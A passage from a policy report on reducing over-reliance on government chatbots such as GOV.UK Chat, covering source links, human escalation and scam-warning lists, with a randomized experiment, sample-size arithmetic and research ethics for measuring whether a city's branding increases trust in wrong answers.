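Every answer should cite the rule or page behind it. GOV.UK Chat does this with a "check this answer" feature, which links to the pages it used. The Government Digital Service (2026) launched the chatbot in its phone app in May, so many more people can now use these links. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors often marked answers inaccurate for being incomplete, so not all of the remaining 10% were false. LITRG's smaller tests suggested lower accuracy on tax.

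Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which source links made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. People can use a source to find out that an answer is wrong, whereas an explanation alone can make the answer feel complete.

However, people have to use the source. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, links the chatbot supplied made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited, though they could also check answers with a prominent search button. Habits varied widely, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who visited more of these sites weren't significantly more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict. A city has an advantage because it can link to the exact paragraph of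 its own rules and quote the relevant sentence.

Users also need a way to reach a person. Some people in the GOV.UK pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and the government is working on a way to transfer users to staff within the same chat. This would be convenient, but a fake chatbot could stage the same transfer and connect its victim to a fake official. The deployer should therefore also tell people to call the number on a tax bill, bank card or other document they already have, rather than rely on a number given in the chat, which an impostor would supply too.

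Human contact won't necessarily make people less deferential. In a second sunscreen experiment, with 1,059 adults, the German researchers attributed the same information to either ChatAI or a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 5.11 for ChatAI). If a chatbot mentions its human experts, people could therefore place more trust in answers those experts have never seen. Staff who take over a conversation should check the chatbot's answer against the rules before confirming it.

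Lastly, the deployer should publish a short list of things the chatbot will never ask for, such as passwords, card numbers, payment or secrecy. The list should appear on the official website and in letters as well as in the chat, since an impostor who copies the chatbot can leave the list out. The deployer also has to keep the list accurate. If the city later lets people pay rent arrears through the chatbot, it must change the list first, or its own service will look like a scam. A list can also make people less suspicious of requests that aren't on it, so it should be broad enough to cover new tricks.

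### How well tested each measure is

In this table, "tested" means experiments have tried the measure with AI advice or AI-written messages, not that it worked. "Partly tested" means the evidence is indirect, conflicting or limited to a few studies.

| Measure | Status | Result so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Tested | Little change in trust and mixed effects on decisions | People may ignore correct advice |
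| AI label | Tested | No detectable loss of persuasion in the largest experiment described here | People may learn less from correct messages |
| Note on where the chatbot fails | Partly tested | Better detection of errors in one study | Regular testing, and too much doubt about right answers on those subjects |
| Removing or rewording cues | Partly tested | Conflicting results for emblem, tone and style | Fakes become harder to recognise if the seal goes |
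| Leaving orders to staff | Partly tested | Strong effect of instructions in human experiments | Delay, and people may neglect real duties |
| Link to the rule | Partly tested | Less reliance on wrong answers, but few people click | Keeping links current, and more time for users |
| Staff and an independent number | Untested | None | Wages and waiting times |
| List of forbidden requests | Untested | None | Limits what the chatbot can do later |

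The untested measures aren't necessarily the weakest. A telephone number on a tax bill would be useful even if it didn't change how much authority people attribute to the chatbot, because a suspicious person could call to check. A deployer with little money might start with the guarantees, the links and the number, and spend less time on the wording of its disclaimer.

### Testing the effect of the name

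A city can't learn from any of this whether its own name makes people too ready to follow its chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues call the effect of branded interfaces understudied, but a large deployer could measure it in a few weeks with only two of the groups proposed earlier, one that sees the city's name and one that doesn't.

The city could recruit paid volunteers and ask them to apply for a permit to run a stall at an imaginary street market. A chatbot would tell them which form to choose and what fee to enter, giving each person one correct answer and one deliberate but harmless error. The researchers would randomize which answer is wrong and whether the error comes first or second. All participants would know that they are using an AI chatbot and could check the correct form and fee on the same page of market rules. They would earn a small bonus for each correct entry, which gives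 them a reason to get it right.

Half the participants see the city's name and seal on the chatbot, and the other half see a plain box labelled "Assistant". The wording of the answers, the layout and the links are the same for both groups.

The main outcome is what people enter on the application. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately, and distinguishing an attempt to check from a successful one. The test can do this with four records for each answer:

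1. whether the person opened the rules
2. whether she found the correct rule
3. what she entered on the form
4. whether she had doubted the answer

The researchers should ask about doubt only after the participant has submitted everything, because the question could make her suspicious. They can log page visits automatically, as Yazan and colleagues did with a browser extension that participants agreed to install. To learn whether she found the rule, they can ask her at the end what the page said.

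Suppose that people act on 40% of wrong answers from the plain chatbot, and the city wants to be able to detect a rise to 50% under its own name. For an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 384 people

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388 people per group, so about 390 is a sensible target. Everyone sees one right and one wrong answer, so the study needs only two groups, or 780 people in total. If each person saw only one answer, it would need four groups and about 1,560 people. The city should also recruit perhaps a tenth more to replace those who drop out or fail attention checks.

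Smaller effects are much more expensive to find. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 people in each group. The city can save money by showing each person several errors, though one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. With three errors each and a correlation of 0.35 between those decisions, the requirement of 390 falls to about

390 × (1 + 2 × 0.35) / 3 ≈ 221 people

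The disadvantage is that someone who catches the first error may distrust everything afterwards. In any case, it is wise to use several different errors across the test so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually convincing mistake.

### Reading the results

Suppose that people follow 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from the plain chatbot. Adding the city's name could then produce any of these patterns:

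| Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | What the city should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70% | Rises to 50% | Tone down the cues or improve the answers, since the name only adds overreliance |
| Rises to 80% | Rises to 50% | Use the break-even formula for each subject |
| Rises to 80% | Stays at 40% | Keep the name, which helps people use good advice |
| Stays at 70% | Falls to 30% | Keep the name, which makes people more careful |
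| Falls to 60% | Falls to 30% | Find out why the name puts people off, and weigh the lost advice against the avoided errors |
| Stays at 70% | Stays at 40% | Rule out a large effect, but not a small one |

When both rates rise by 10 points, the city should apply the formula using the error rate from its own tests on real questions, because half the answers in the experiment are deliberately wrong.

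Records of whether people checked the rules can help explain a rise in harmful actions. If fewer people open the rules when they see the city's seal, they are probably trusting the city's name instead of checking, and quoting the rule in the answer might help. If they open the page as often but fail to find the right passage, the page needs rewriting. It would be most worrying if people found the correct rule and still entered what the chatbot told them, because that would be close to obedience in the strict sense, and a better link to the rules wouldn't fix it.

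A result of "no significant difference" would not rule out a difference large enough to matter. With 390 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference in wrong answers followed extends about 7 percentage points on either side of the observed value. Even if the observed difference were zero, a chatbot that gives 100,000 wrong answers a year could still lead to as many as 7,000 additional mistakes. The city should plan an equivalence test, like the one in the coins experiment.

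The test is also less sensitive to changes in the gap between right and wrong answers. With these rates and 390 people per group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 13 points in that gap. A city that cares mainly about the gap would have to recruit more people or show each person more answers.

If the name does cause harm, the city could have a third group of about 390 people try the chatbot with its cues reworded, to see whether that remedy works. The city should repeat the test after a major change of model or design, because people's experience with AI changes quickly.

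### The ethics of planting errors

A deployer should never plant errors in a live public service. Someone who asks a city's AI system about her eviction hasn't agreed to an experiment, and a correction an hour later may come after she has handed over the keys. Even tests with volunteers shouldn't include errors about medicine, benefits, immigration or emergencies, because the volunteers may remember the false information and rely on it later.

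An imaginary market avoids most of this danger, since nobody can apply a false rule about a permit that doesn't exist. But people may be less careful with an invented permit than with their own home, and the bonus only partly reduces that difference. The test therefore gives better evidence on whether the name matters than on what share of residents would follow a real mistake.

Consent is harder to arrange, because if the researchers announce that half the answers are wrong, everyone will check and the test will measure nothing useful. Researchers can instead tell volunteers that the study withholds some details until the end, that they may leave at any time without losing their basic pay, and that the software records which pages they open. An ethics committee should approve the plan first, as one did for the study by Yazan and colleagues, which also included deliberate errors.

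After the test, the researchers should show every participant which answers they falsified, why they did so, and what the correct answers were. It is fairest to pay everyone the bonus, so that nobody loses it for trusting a falsified answer. The researchers should also let participants withdraw their data.

The test could also hurt the city's reputation, because volunteers who learn that a chatbot with the city's seal misled them on purpose may doubt the city's real one. A university could run the test with the city's permission and tell volunteers so at the end, though the seal has to look real during the task. An employer that tests its own staff should keep individual results from their managers, because an employee can't freely agree to a test that might count against her.

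On the live site, the city can learn from errors it didn't plant. Each week, it could have experts check a random sample of real answers, then contact users who had received a wrong one and had left an address for this purpose. It would contact them mainly to correct the mistake, but could also ask whether they had acted on it. The people who reply won't represent all users, and the errors won't have been randomly assigned. Still, the replies would give the city some evidence of what people do with wrong answers, which the New York reporting couldn't show.
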